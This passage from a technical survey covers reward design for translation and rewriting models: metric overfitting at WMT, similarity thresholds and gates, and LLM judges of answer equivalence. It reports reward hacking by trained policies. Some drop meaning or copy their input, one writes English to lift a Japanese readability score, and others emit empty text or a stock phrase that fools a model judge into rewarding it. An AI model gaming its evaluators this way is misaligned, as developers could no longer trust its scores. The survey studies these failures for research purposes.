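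Results were much the same with model judges. In Chinese-to-English translation, selecting outputs with the open judge Prometheus 2 raised its own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with a second judge, InstructScore, also improved its own score and lowered COMET and chrF.

#### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose replacing the inflated score with an estimate of what it would have been without interference. Their method, MintAdjust, starts with translations that no metric has influenced and learns to predict their COMET scores from other metrics:

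adjusted COMET = f(chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX)

The function f is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees. The developer then applies f to the translations picked with COMET. If their COMET scores have risen and the other four scores haven't, the adjusted score stays about the same. The method needs no human ratings.

The MintAdjust correction was tested on a Tower system that had picked its translations with COMET at WMT 2024. The system had ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic scores, but not by human ratings. The test measured soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 if a metric separates every pair of systems with the same confidence as the human ratings do. Raw COMET scored 0.8277 and MintAdjust 0.8278. In comparisons with the strongest competitors, MintAdjust raised the accuracy from 0.6775 to 0.6846.

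The gains are very small. One variant reached 0.8656 by using only metrics that have a reference and learning from every other system in the competition, but it was the best of many variants tried on the same test data. The correction can't remove errors that COMET shares with the metrics it learns from. The more useful finding may be that xCOMET and MetricX, at 0.8199 and 0.8219, ranked the Tower system no more accurately than COMET did, so switching to either of them would not have helped.

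### WMT25: first by metrics, lower with people

In 2025, WMT's human raters assessed a translation model trained by reinforcement learning on metrics. The model was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from the Chinese company Tencent. Its developers describe the training in *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025). They used GRPO with a reward that had four parts:

- the score from XCOMET-XXL, the largest version of xCOMET;
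- a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3, with prompts adapted from GEMBA;
- the overlap between the translation and the reference in technical terms and other key words, which xCOMET may miss;
- a penalty for repetition, which they added because models tended to repeat themselves late in training.

The WMT organizers' automatic ranking averaged five scores with equal weight. Two came from GEMBA, with GPT-4.1 and Command A as judges, and the others from xCOMET, CometKiwi and MetricX. The training Tencent describes used metrics related to all of these except MetricX, including CometKiwi for filtering training data.

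Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human raters, who marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100, placed it lower in most of those pairs. The table shows some of Kocmi and colleagues' results. A range of ranks means that the ratings don't clearly separate those places. Human translations are included as one of the competitors.

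| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine translation | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English to Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 91.8 | 92.9 | 2–3 |
| English to Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| English to Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
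| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 19 |

This small model is very good in all but a few languages, but its ranking exaggerates how good it is. Among open models of up to 20 billion parameters, it was the best in 10 of the 16 language pairs. Outside Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai, it averaged only 3.5 points less than Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 0-to-100 scale. But human raters placed it joint first in only two pairs, Italian and Korean.

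#### The Egyptian Arabic result

The score of 3.2 more likely reflects the use of the wrong dialect than a collapse in quality. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian. They don't name Shy-hunyuan-MT as one of these systems, but the ratings are consistent with this explanation. Nine systems scored between 0.9 and 3.7, and the next lowest scored 29.0. A heavy penalty for the wrong dialect would explain this gap much better than ordinary differences in quality would.

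The nine systems include a public translation service and general language models that the organizers only prompted, so a system could fail this way without any training on metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first by automatic score, ahead of GPT-4.1, which people rated at 77.0. Metrics such as CometKiwi receive no label for the target language, and a policy trained on a score that can't distinguish the dialects isn't rewarded for writing the right one. The result is therefore better evidence of a blind spot in the metrics than of interference.

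The results for Bhojpuri and Maasai also need a separate explanation, because the organizers ranked systems for those languages only by chrF++, which wasn't part of Tencent's reward. For Bhojpuri, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked far down both by chrF++ and with human raters. For Maasai, it ranked first by chrF++ but sixth with human raters, and even the best translations scored below 10.

#### How much training on metrics explains

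The organizers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favor systems that use metrics to choose their outputs. After the human evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues wrote only that the discrepancy "may be due to" the metrics in Shy-hunyuan-MT's training. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or selection. Their caution is justified because people rated only the finished model, not the same model before reinforcement learning, so nobody can tell how much of its lead in automatic scores came from training on metrics.

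Command A, a general language model with 111 billion parameters, allows a closer comparison. The organizers tested the plain model, and one team entered CommandA-WMT, a preference-tuned version that used minimum Bayes risk decoding and a reasoning step. Lower numbers are better in the automatic ranking. The Korean human scores are error penalties, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Language pair | Automatic rank, plain | Automatic rank, tuned | Human score, plain | Human score, tuned |
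|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The tuned version had a better automatic rank than the plain model in all seven language pairs, and human raters also preferred it in five. In Czech to German, raters slightly preferred the plain model, although the automatic rank had improved nearly as much as in Czech to Ukrainian. In Egyptian Arabic, the human score fell by more than half. A developer who saw only the automatic ranks could not have identified the two pairs in which the tuned version was worse. The two versions differed in several ways, so the comparison can't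 isolate the effect of any one metric.

### WMT26: everyone gets human raters

The 2025 automatic ranking also determined which systems people would rate, usually about 18 per language pair. A system that the metrics overrated could therefore displace one they underrated. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would rate every system in 2026, with no automatic preselection. WMT (2026) planned to sample the weaker systems less often as ratings came in.

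The resulting ratings include a test of selecting translations by metric, because Kanojia and colleagues entered translations chosen this way in the competition. They needed substitute references for language pairs that had none. They first compared three metrics on the human ratings from WMT25. Among the best-rated translations, MetricX had a correlation of 0.495 with the ratings, xCOMET 0.166 and CometKiwi 0.071. They therefore used MetricX and added a penalty for text in the wrong language, which eliminated the flagged cases.

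The selected translations ranked 13th of 44 systems, with an average human score of 75.8. Their quality depended heavily on which model had produced them. People rated those from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro within about 2 points of the six strongest systems on the same passages, but those from open models trailed by 14 to 17 points. The passages where the selector chose an open model's translation were no harder, since Gemini's own entry scored 82.5 on them and 82.8 on the others.

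MetricX predicts an amount of error, so lower is better. For four of the seven models, the results were:

| Model | Average MetricX error, all candidates | Human score of the selected translations |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |

Google's TranslateGemma had the best average MetricX score of all seven, and HY-MT1.5, a later model from Tencent's Hunyuan team, was close behind Gemini. MetricX correctly gave the other three open models much worse scores, but its ranking of all seven was practically unrelated to the human ranking.

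Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some of the candidate models on the same family of metrics, but didn't test whether this explains the result. Differences in prompting could also have contributed, because TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 used their own prompt templates while the other models received the organizers' instructions, and raters judged partly on whether those instructions were followed. Access to video may be another reason. The gap was widest on spoken material, where raters compared the translations with the video while MetricX had only the transcript.

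Selection sometimes works better than this. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had language models compare candidates two at a time and vote. In tests on the WMT25 data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. Their entry was one of the six strongest systems in the comparison by Kanojia and colleagues, within about 3 points of Gemini on both groups of passages.

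Older metrics have fallen far behind in the WMT metrics competition. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces the 2026 results. On a measure that averages agreement with human ratings for passages and for whole systems, Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge reached 0.830, chrF 0.746, COMET 0.736 and XCOMET-XXL 0.681. chrF, which counts shared characters, now agrees with people better than the metric on which Tencent trained its 2025 model. Interference could be one cause, since developers often optimize for learned metrics and seldom for chrF. But learned metrics also have difficulty with strong systems in general, and the results can't separate the two causes.

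Tencent now evaluates its models with TransRubric, in which model judges list the errors in a translation and then score it. *Hy-MT3* uses two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek's own translations, made with reasoning turned on, had the highest average of all systems when DeepSeek was the judge but came fourth when GPT-OSS-120B was. This is consistent with a bias toward its own output, but the evidence is weak because DeepSeek's translations without reasoning moved by only one place among its competitors between the two judges.

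### What overstatement does to a threshold

A developer who sets a threshold using ordinary outputs learns how the score relates to meaning for those outputs. Suppose the hospital has people label the starting policy's rewrites and chooses a threshold of 0.85. If training then raises the score by 0.02 without changing how well the rewrites preserve meaning, a rewrite that scores 0.85 is only as faithful as one that scored 0.83 before training, so the threshold is now too lenient.

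Raising the threshold to 0.87 wouldn't fix this. In the experiment with COMET, about a third of the sentences accounted for the disagreement with chrF. If a third of the hospital's rewrites score 0.06 too high and the rest are scored accurately, the average inflation is again 0.02. The higher threshold would then accept rewrites that score 0.87 but should score 0.81, and reject accurately scored rewrites at 0.86.

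Training for readability can also make a threshold too lenient, even if the score's errors don't change, by increasing the share of accepted rewrites that don't preserve the original meaning.

The WMT26 selections suggest how much MetricX can overstate quality. The best-rated WMT25 translations had an average human score of 94.2 and an average MetricX error of 6.13, so a developer might have considered any error below 6.13 safe. The TranslateGemma outputs that the selector kept in 2026 had an average error of 3.29, well below that limit, but their average human score was only 54.1. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the 2026 test contained many short spoken passages, which get lower MetricX errors.

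A stricter limit would probably not have helped much either. Among the selected translations, the correlation between MetricX and human ratings was −0.12 overall and 0.07 for documents without video or images. Selection had already removed most of the differences in quality that MetricX could detect. A developer would need human labels for the trained policy's outputs, and possibly a different score, to set a useful threshold.

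## Rewriting tasks where meaning preservation is the side constraint

In translation, the goal is to convey the meaning, so training usually raises the meaning-preservation score directly. In rewriting tasks, the policy earns its main reward for something else, such as plain words or a polite tone, and must preserve the meaning as well. This is harder because changing the meaning is often the easiest way to earn the main reward. For example, a policy can most easily make a complaint polite by removing the complaint, or simplify a rule by leaving out its exception.

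Suppose the hospital's main reward is Flesch reading ease, an old formula that gives higher values to easier text:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

| Text | Reading ease |
|---|---|
| Original: Administer one tablet orally twice daily with food. | 40 |
| Near-copy: Administer one tablet by mouth twice daily with food. | 66 |
| Faithful rewrite: Take one pill by mouth two times a day with a meal. | 110 |
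| Drifted rewrite: Take one pill with food. | 117 |

The near-copy is safe, but the patient still has to read "administer" and "tablet". The drifted rewrite omits the frequency and receives the highest reward. A policy *copies* when the constraint outweighs the main reward and *drifts* when the reverse is true. In this example, a false pass would receive more reward than a faithful rewrite, so the third premise holds.

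Meaning drifts easily when the reward doesn't penalize it. In *RephQA* (2025), which covers public health questions, the most effective version of GRPO with a readability reward lowered the school grade needed to read the answers by 41.4% on average. However, the accuracy of the answers often declined, especially for facts and suggestions.

### Four weightings of the same reward

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, trained one model four times with different weights, which makes the range between copying and drifting visible. The model rewrote arguments from reviews and online forums that were hostile, overemotional or hard to follow. A classifier's estimate of appropriateness was the main reward, and BERTScore between the rewrite and the original was the meaning-preservation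 score:

R = w × appropriateness + (1 − w) × BERTScore

They optimized this with PPO and a KL penalty, starting from an instruction-following version of LLaMA. Native English speakers then rated the rewrites from 1 to 5 and, separately, compared them in pairs to produce a ranking of six versions of each argument:

| Version | Classifier accepts | BERTScore | Human rating, appropriateness | Human rating, meaning kept | Average human rank |
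|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62% | 0.62 | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| w = 0.4 | 37% | 0.81 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| w = 0.5 | 83% | 0.47 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| w = 0.6 | 93% | 0.36 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| w = 1 | 96% | 0.25 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Human writers | 77% | 0.39 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

With w at 0.4, the policy mostly copied its input, and the classifier accepted fewer of its rewrites than before training. Raising w to 0.5 made the policy rewrite heavily, and word-level similarity to the input, where an exact copy scores 1, fell from 0.73 to 0.30.

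The averages suggest why the change was so abrupt. Moving from the near-copies to the freer rewrites gains about 0.45 in appropriateness, if the acceptance rate stands in for the classifier's average score, and loses about 0.34 in BERTScore. The freer rewrites earn more as soon as

0.45 w > 0.34 (1 − w)

which happens at a w of about 0.43. A weighted sum has no preference for the middle. Below that weight copying pays better, above it rewriting does, and a developer looking for a compromise has little room to find one.

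The policy with w at 0.5 had the best combined automatic score, a geometric mean of acceptance, BERTScore and a fluency measure, but it came last of the six on the corresponding mean of the human ratings. Although the classifier that supplied the main reward accepted far more of its rewrites than the starting model's, raters found them no more appropriate (3.15 against 3.22) and scored them 0.79 points lower for meaning.

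BERTScore may also overrate the trained policies. Interpolating between the policies with w at 0.6 and 0.5 gives a human rating for meaning of about 3.1 at a BERTScore of 0.39. The human writers had the same BERTScore but a rating of 3.5. The comparison can't show that training caused the difference, because the human writers may have chosen words that BERTScore matches poorly.

Readers preferred the rewrites that drifted from the original meaning. They ranked the policy trained for appropriateness alone first for 45% of the arguments, and the policy that nearly copied its input last for 52%. The raters judged overall quality and appropriateness as readers, and Ziegenbein and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the arguments might have judged differently. A general preference rating is therefore a poor check on meaning, and a reward model trained on such preferences would probably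 encourage drift.

Some raters also said that rewrites by the most popular policy had flipped or neutralized an argument's stance, either by adding counterarguments or by changing a single word, such as "not" to "is". This was rare and mostly affected short arguments. That policy had no similarity reward, but adding one would have done little to prevent the single-word changes, because they barely change similarity scores.

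#### When the stated weights mislead

The weights in the formula are also a poor guide to how strongly each term affects the policy. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so a term has an effect only to the extent that it varies within that group. If the readability scores of eight rewrites have a standard deviation of 0.20 and their similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, readability contributes ten times as much to the differences in reward, even with equal weights. A policy whose rewrites are all about equally similar to the source can therefore learn almost entirely from the main reward.

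*MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that a second reward can lead a policy to abandon its task. In one experiment, training rewarded translations into Japanese for accuracy and readability. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model wrote in English instead, which raised its score on the Japanese readability formula.

### Similarity rewards that favor copying

Detoxification, which means rewriting an insulting message so that it makes the same point without the insults, requires changes to exactly the words that carry much of the similarity. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained Llama and Qwen models for this with GRPO and the reward

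R = λ × P(non-toxic) + cosine similarity to the original

where Sentence-BERT supplies the vectors. Their evaluation of earlier systems shows what the second term encourages:

| Rewrites by | Classified as non-toxic | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 95.5% | 77.3 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4% | 59.2 |
| ParaDetox | 90.3% | 85.8 |
| YOPO | 82.3% | 89.4 |
| T5 after ordinary fine-tuning | 62.7% | 88.6 |

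T5 left more than a third of the messages toxic, yet its outputs scored much higher on similarity than the human rewrites. A threshold of 85 on this scale would reject the average human rewrite and accept the average T5 output. DetoxLLM matches the human writers on toxicity, but its outputs are much further from the source, at least by this score. A similarity between 60 and 90 can therefore reflect good rewriting, rewriting that changes too little, or real loss of content.

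*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a benchmark of detoxification in nine languages, also criticizes measures that compare only input and output, because they work poorly when the task requires substantial rewording. It instead averages the output's similarity to the input with its similarity to a human-written rewrite. This helps with evaluation but requires human rewrites, and Yu and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because it can use messages that nobody has rewritten.

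Developers can also shape the similarity reward so that it does not push the policy toward near-copies. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) does this for a policy that rewrites sentences to make them harder to translate. The shaping and the weights came from preliminary experiments, so they offer little guidance for another task.

### Thresholds in place of graded similarity

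A threshold removes the incentive to copy beyond a certain point. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, used one to train small models that rewrite web pages into better training text for other language models. The main reward was the improvement in a quality grade of up to 5 from DataMan, a language model trained to assess such text. Three faithfulness checks each added a point:

R = 3 × (change in grade) + [BERTScore ≥ 0.65] + [same format] + [length ≤ 1.25 × original]

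Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum despite the thresholds. Raising the grade by one point adds as much reward as passing all three checks, so the policy could have increased its reward by failing the checks in exchange for a higher grade.

The share of pages with the top grade rose from 20% to 60%, and the average BERTScore was 0.75, well above the threshold. The untrained model, only prompted to rewrite, averaged 0.69, and a policy trained without the BERTScore check averaged 0.56. The result was also much less sensitive to the reward weights than in the experiments by Ziegenbein and colleagues. All four rewards rose during training whether the quality grade had a weight of 1, 3 or 6, though the faithfulness rewards fluctuated more at 6.

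The threshold is one likely reason, and the task is probably another. A web page full of menus, advertisements and bad grammar can be improved a lot without changing its content, and in a sample of 100 rewrites the most common operations were paraphrasing and removing irrelevant material. Rewrites that wrongly pass the meaning check have less of an advantage over faithful ones on such pages than on a one-line medical instruction in which every word matters.

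Both failures appeared when Yu and Xiong changed the rewards. Without the three checks, the quality grade rose quickly while BERTScore and the other measures fell, and the policy added loosely related history to a page of facts about Gallipoli. Small language models trained on its rewrites averaged 0.195 on 22 tests, while those trained on the full method's rewrites averaged 0.217. Models trained without any rewritten text averaged 0.190.

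When Yu and Xiong replaced the quality grade with an estimate of how much each text would help a model in training, the policy could not find rewrites that reliably raised this reward. By the end of the run, it was copying its input instead of rewriting it. A policy that can't earn the main reward can still earn the faithfulness rewards by leaving the text unchanged. Yu and Xiong expected the same outcome from removing the quality reward altogether, so they left out that run.

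To check meaning, a model listed the key points of each original and counted how many the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted, a method that differs in kind from BERTScore. Over 30,000 texts, the trained policy's rewrites supported 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer than rewrites from two prompting methods. This is a reasonable held-out check, although no human raters confirmed the results.

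Some changes in meaning remain even in the rewritten Gallipoli page, which Yu and Xiong present as an example of strict faithfulness. Their policy wrote that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", though the original mentions no advances. It also described the number of deaths as "casualties", a word that can include the wounded. In another example, it turned a job candidate's tentative answer to a programming question, introduced with "i THINK", into a flat statement. None of these changes would lower BERTScore much, and some may have raised the quality grade by making the text sound more authoritative.

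#### Drift in small steps

The choice of what to compare matters as much as the threshold. *RLDE* (2026) describes a policy that edits a document repeatedly, with rewards for readability, fluency and grammar. If Pₜ is the text after t edits, the penalty for lost meaning is

max(0, τ − cos(Pₜ, Pₜ₊₁))

so each version is compared only with the one before it. A cosine of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of 32 degrees. Two such edits in the same direction can move the text 64 degrees from the original, a cosine of 0.45, and three can move it 95 degrees, a cosine of −0.09. Every edit satisfies the constraint, even though the final text may have nothing to do with the first.

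Real edits are seldom so regular, but the hospital's instruction could lose its content in the same way. One edit changes "Administer one tablet orally" to "Take one tablet", the next shortens "twice daily" to "daily", and a third drops "daily". The paper identifies deletion as a way to exploit a readability reward and adds a penalty for short outputs, but the penalty also compares each version with the previous one. Comparing every version with the original would fix this without extra computation.

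### Simplification and missing details

Leaving out details makes a text simpler, and some omissions are acceptable, so raters have to decide which details mattered. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakova and Sorokin (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT model to rewrite Russian texts for learners at levels A1 (beginner), A2 and B1 (intermediate). They sampled up to seven simplifications per text, scored their difficulty with another model and trained YandexGPT to prefer the one that best suited the target level. They instructed YandexGPT in the prompt to preserve the content, but did not use a meaning score to choose between simplifications.

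Three native speakers then rated 60 simplifications from 1 to 5 for adequacy, meaning that the text kept the important information and added or changed nothing. An encoder also measured similarity on the full test set:

| Target level | Source | Average cosine | Human adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Educational texts | 0.82 | 3.53 |
| A1 | Science news | 0.70 | 3.53 |
| A2 | Educational texts | 0.90 | 4.87 |
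| A2 | Science news | 0.83 | 4.75 |
| B1 | Educational texts | 0.93 | 4.87 |
| B1 | Science news | 0.90 | 4.93 |

The policy preserved meaning well at A2 and B1 without any constraint. At A1, where the average sentence shrank from 17.8 words to 3.5, it lost content as it simplified. "Land is expensive in the city" at A2 became "The city is expensive" at A1, and 500 photographs became "many photos". The raters didn't assess the model before training, so some of this loss may come from the difficulty of the level rather than the optimization.

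Cosine similarity would have been a poor guide to human ratings of adequacy. Educational texts at A1 and science news at A2 had almost the same average cosine (0.82 and 0.83), but their adequacy ratings differed by more than a point. The two kinds of A1 text differed by 0.12 in average cosine but not in adequacy. The human averages are rough because only 60 texts were rated, but a gap of more than a point is large.

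*Right at My Level* (Jeong, Park and Yu, 2026) added a constraint to a similar task in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The main reward was the increase in the share of content words that a learner at the target level should know. To measure whether the meaning was preserved, they matched each original sentence with the one to four rewritten sentences most similar to it and ran an entailment model in both directions. A pair scored 1 if each side entailed the other, 0.5 if only one did, and 0 otherwise. The total reward was a weighted sum of the vocabulary reward, the average of these scores, and a judge model's rating of how natural the text sounded.

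However, the average dilutes omissions. If a ten-sentence leaflet loses one exception, the affected sentence's score drops from 1 to 0.5, but the leaflet's score drops only from 1 to 0.95. Removing a few difficult words could easily raise the reward by more than that 0.05. An invented sentence may not lower the score at all, since it need not belong to any pair.

To prevent copying, Jeong and colleagues subtracted 0.05 × J from the reward, where J is the Jaccard overlap between the too-difficult words in the original and those in the rewrite. This is more precise than penalizing similarity in general because it applies only to words the policy was supposed to replace, so the policy can keep easy words from the original without losing reward.

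In English, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the share of suitable words from 72.6% to 81.6% and the entailment score from 75.3 to 80.8, while the naturalness rating fell from 86.9 to 82.9. By these measures, the policy neither copied its input nor drifted from its meaning. But the gain in meaning preservation was measured with the kind of entailment score that training rewarded, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they relied largely on automatic scores and that their small entailment model makes mistakes.

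Their printed examples lose a little meaning. An English article describes the inventor of pigeon photography as an apothecary who also used pigeons to deliver medications. The policy's versions call him "a man named Julius Neubronner from Germany" and "a German man", omitting the profession that explains the deliveries. In a Chinese passage on Captain Cook's voyages, "plunder" became "taking things" in the easiest version. Both changes may help a learner, but a historian would probably object to the second.

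### Summaries rewarded for entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, reversed the usual roles. They rewarded one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles for being entailed by the article, and relied on a KL penalty to keep the summaries informative and well written:

R = (1 − α) × log P(entailed) + α × log(π₀/π)

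Here π₀ is a model already trained to summarize. Raters saw summaries of 100 articles and answered yes or no to each question, with instructions to answer no for any slight flaw. The results below are for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters:

| Version | Entailed, by the classifier | Fully supported, by raters | Covers the main points, by raters | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
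| Before reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

The weaker penalty gave better summaries on everything raters assessed except comprehensibility, which stayed near 99%. With that penalty, the classifier's figure rose by 30.8 points and the raters' by 29.3, so the classifier overstated the gain only slightly. With the stronger penalty, the classifier's figure rose by 19.3 points and the raters' by only 11.7. The two versions also sampled text at different temperatures, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

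This is good evidence that a policy can train directly on an entailment score and become more faithful to its source. The score is less reliable as a measure of how many summaries are faithful. The classifier accepted about 95% of the final summaries, while 43% of the raters' answers found something unsupported. Of the 39 summaries that a majority of raters faulted, 28 contained small inventions such as a name, a number or a job title, and the classifier had accepted most of those. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, which was true but appeared nowhere in the article.

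The policies left out some details, because any detail could be wrong and a check that the article supports the summary does not penalize omission. The two larger models shortened their summaries slightly, but the smallest, with 220 million parameters, cut them to half the length of the reference summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model gives a low probability to uninformative summaries, so the KL penalty does more to discourage them. Copying was less of a problem, as the average copied passage grew only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.98 on their measure.

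A shorter summary can be better, and raters found that these summaries covered the main points more often. In the hospital's case, the same reward could favor a rewrite as short as "Take a pill".

### A gate on task consistency

A hard gate takes the trade-off out of the reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, trained a policy to rewrite worked solutions to mathematics problems, so that another model could learn from them with less damage to its other abilities. The main reward had two parts. One favored rewrites that the original model would itself be likely to produce, and the other favored variety among the ten rewrites of each solution. Both counted only if the rewrite passed a check g:

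R = g × (1 + λ₁ × likelihood reward + λ₂ × variety reward)

A rule first compares the final answer with the correct one. If the answers match, a large language model judges whether the reasoning is valid, and g is 1 only if both checks succeed.

With Llama 3.2 at 3 billion parameters, 75.0% of the trained policy's rewrites passed, compared with 71.6% when a softer penalty replaced the gate and 66% to 67% for two methods that only prompt the model. A model trained on the rewrites from the hard gate also averaged higher on mathematics tests, 21.1 against 19.5. Wang and colleagues kept the original solution only for the remaining quarter of the data, where rewriting had failed. Copying is therefore a deliberate fallback, and the policy does not have to stay close to the original solution elsewhere.

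The approach works partly because mathematics has final answers that a simple rule can verify. The gate also doesn't protect the full meaning, since a rewrite that solves the problem by another route passes if its reasoning is sound. That is fine for training data but would not be for a legal argument. The pass rates come from the same check that was used to train the policy. Wang and colleagues state that nobody has compared the check's judgments of reasoning with human annotations, so an unknown share of the improvement could be false passes.

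### Who checked the meaning

Six of these studies give enough detail to compare how they checked the meaning after training:

| Study | Meaning score in training | Check of meaning afterwards | Raters also saw the starting model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegenbein and colleagues | BERTScore in a weighted sum | Human ratings of 225 arguments | Yes |
| Roit and colleagues | Entailment, as the main reward | Human ratings for 100 articles | Yes |
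| Mustakova and Sorokin | None | Human ratings of 60 texts | No |
| Yu and Xiong | BERTScore threshold in a weighted sum | Model-based count of key points | No raters |
| Jeong and colleagues | Two-way entailment in a weighted sum | Largely automatic scores | No raters reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Answer rule and model judge, as a gate | The same gate | No raters |

People rated meaning in three of the six studies, but only Ziegenbein and colleagues set a meaning-preservation score against a different main reward and collected human ratings before and after training. Of their three policies with a similarity reward, one copied its input and two lost meaning. Their model and classifier date from 2023, and their reward was a plain weighted sum, so the result is weak evidence about thresholds or gates. The designs that behaved better are supported only by automatic metrics.

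None of the six studies counted false passes as training progressed. Yu and Xiong plotted their rewards during training for 128 texts. Their plot shows that the scores improved together, but not whether they remained accurate. Roit and colleagues came closest by following the summaries of 200 articles through training. They compared versions 4,000 steps apart and examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed".

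The policy left out a detail such as a place, a time or a reason in 27 cases, and replaced a specific detail with a broader one in 13. It changed the central claim in 16 and swapped a person or thing for another in 8, with some summaries changing in more than one way. One early summary reported arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" after the death of a three-year-old boy. The later version, which the classifier accepted, omitted the suspicion and made the boy four. The analysis records the omission but not the changed age. The sample included only cases where the classifier's verdict changed, so it excluded any unfaithful summary that the classifier accepted throughout.

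## Model judges that decide whether two answers are equivalent

In the mathematics gate of Wang and colleagues, a rule compared the final answers and a language model judged only the reasoning. Many developers now leave the comparison of answers to a language model too. The judge J receives a question q, a reference answer a* and the policy's answer o, and returns a verdict:

J(q, a*, o) → yes or no

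The reward is 1 if the judge model classifies the policy's answer as equivalent to the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. This is a meaning-preservation score with only two values, with the reference answer taking the place of a source text. Suppose a hospital trains a policy to answer patients' questions, and one reference answer is "one tablet every 12 hours". The judge should accept "a pill twice a day" and reject "a pill twice a week".

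### Why developers gave up exact matching

A rule that compares strings would reject a correct answer written differently from the reference. The better mathematics checkers can parse formulas, but they still fail to match pairs such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, 22% on the hardest mathematics dataset and over 40% on general science questions.

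When a checker rejects good answers, it withholds reward from them, and the policy can learn odd habits as a result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a policy that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. The review also covers an audit in which four configurations of common checkers judged the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The share they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

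A model judge can recover many of the correct answers that rules reject. Huang and colleagues applied the rules first, then used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to check only the answers the rules had rejected. A policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for one trained on the rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model judge matters most when the answers are hard to verify. Free text, such as a rewritten instruction, is an extreme case because no practical set of rules covers every faithful wording.

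### More accurate judges that failed in training

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same small judge for verification. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But when they trained a policy with it, the reward surged after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o, grading samples as an outside check, marked fewer answers correct. The policy had learned to submit nearly empty or meaningless text. Its best version averaged 55.6%, lower than with the judge before fine-tuning.

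The run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collapsed more completely. It trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as the judge. On new questions, 94% of the policy's outputs were the same short phrase, an introduction to a solution with no solution after it. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's outputs.

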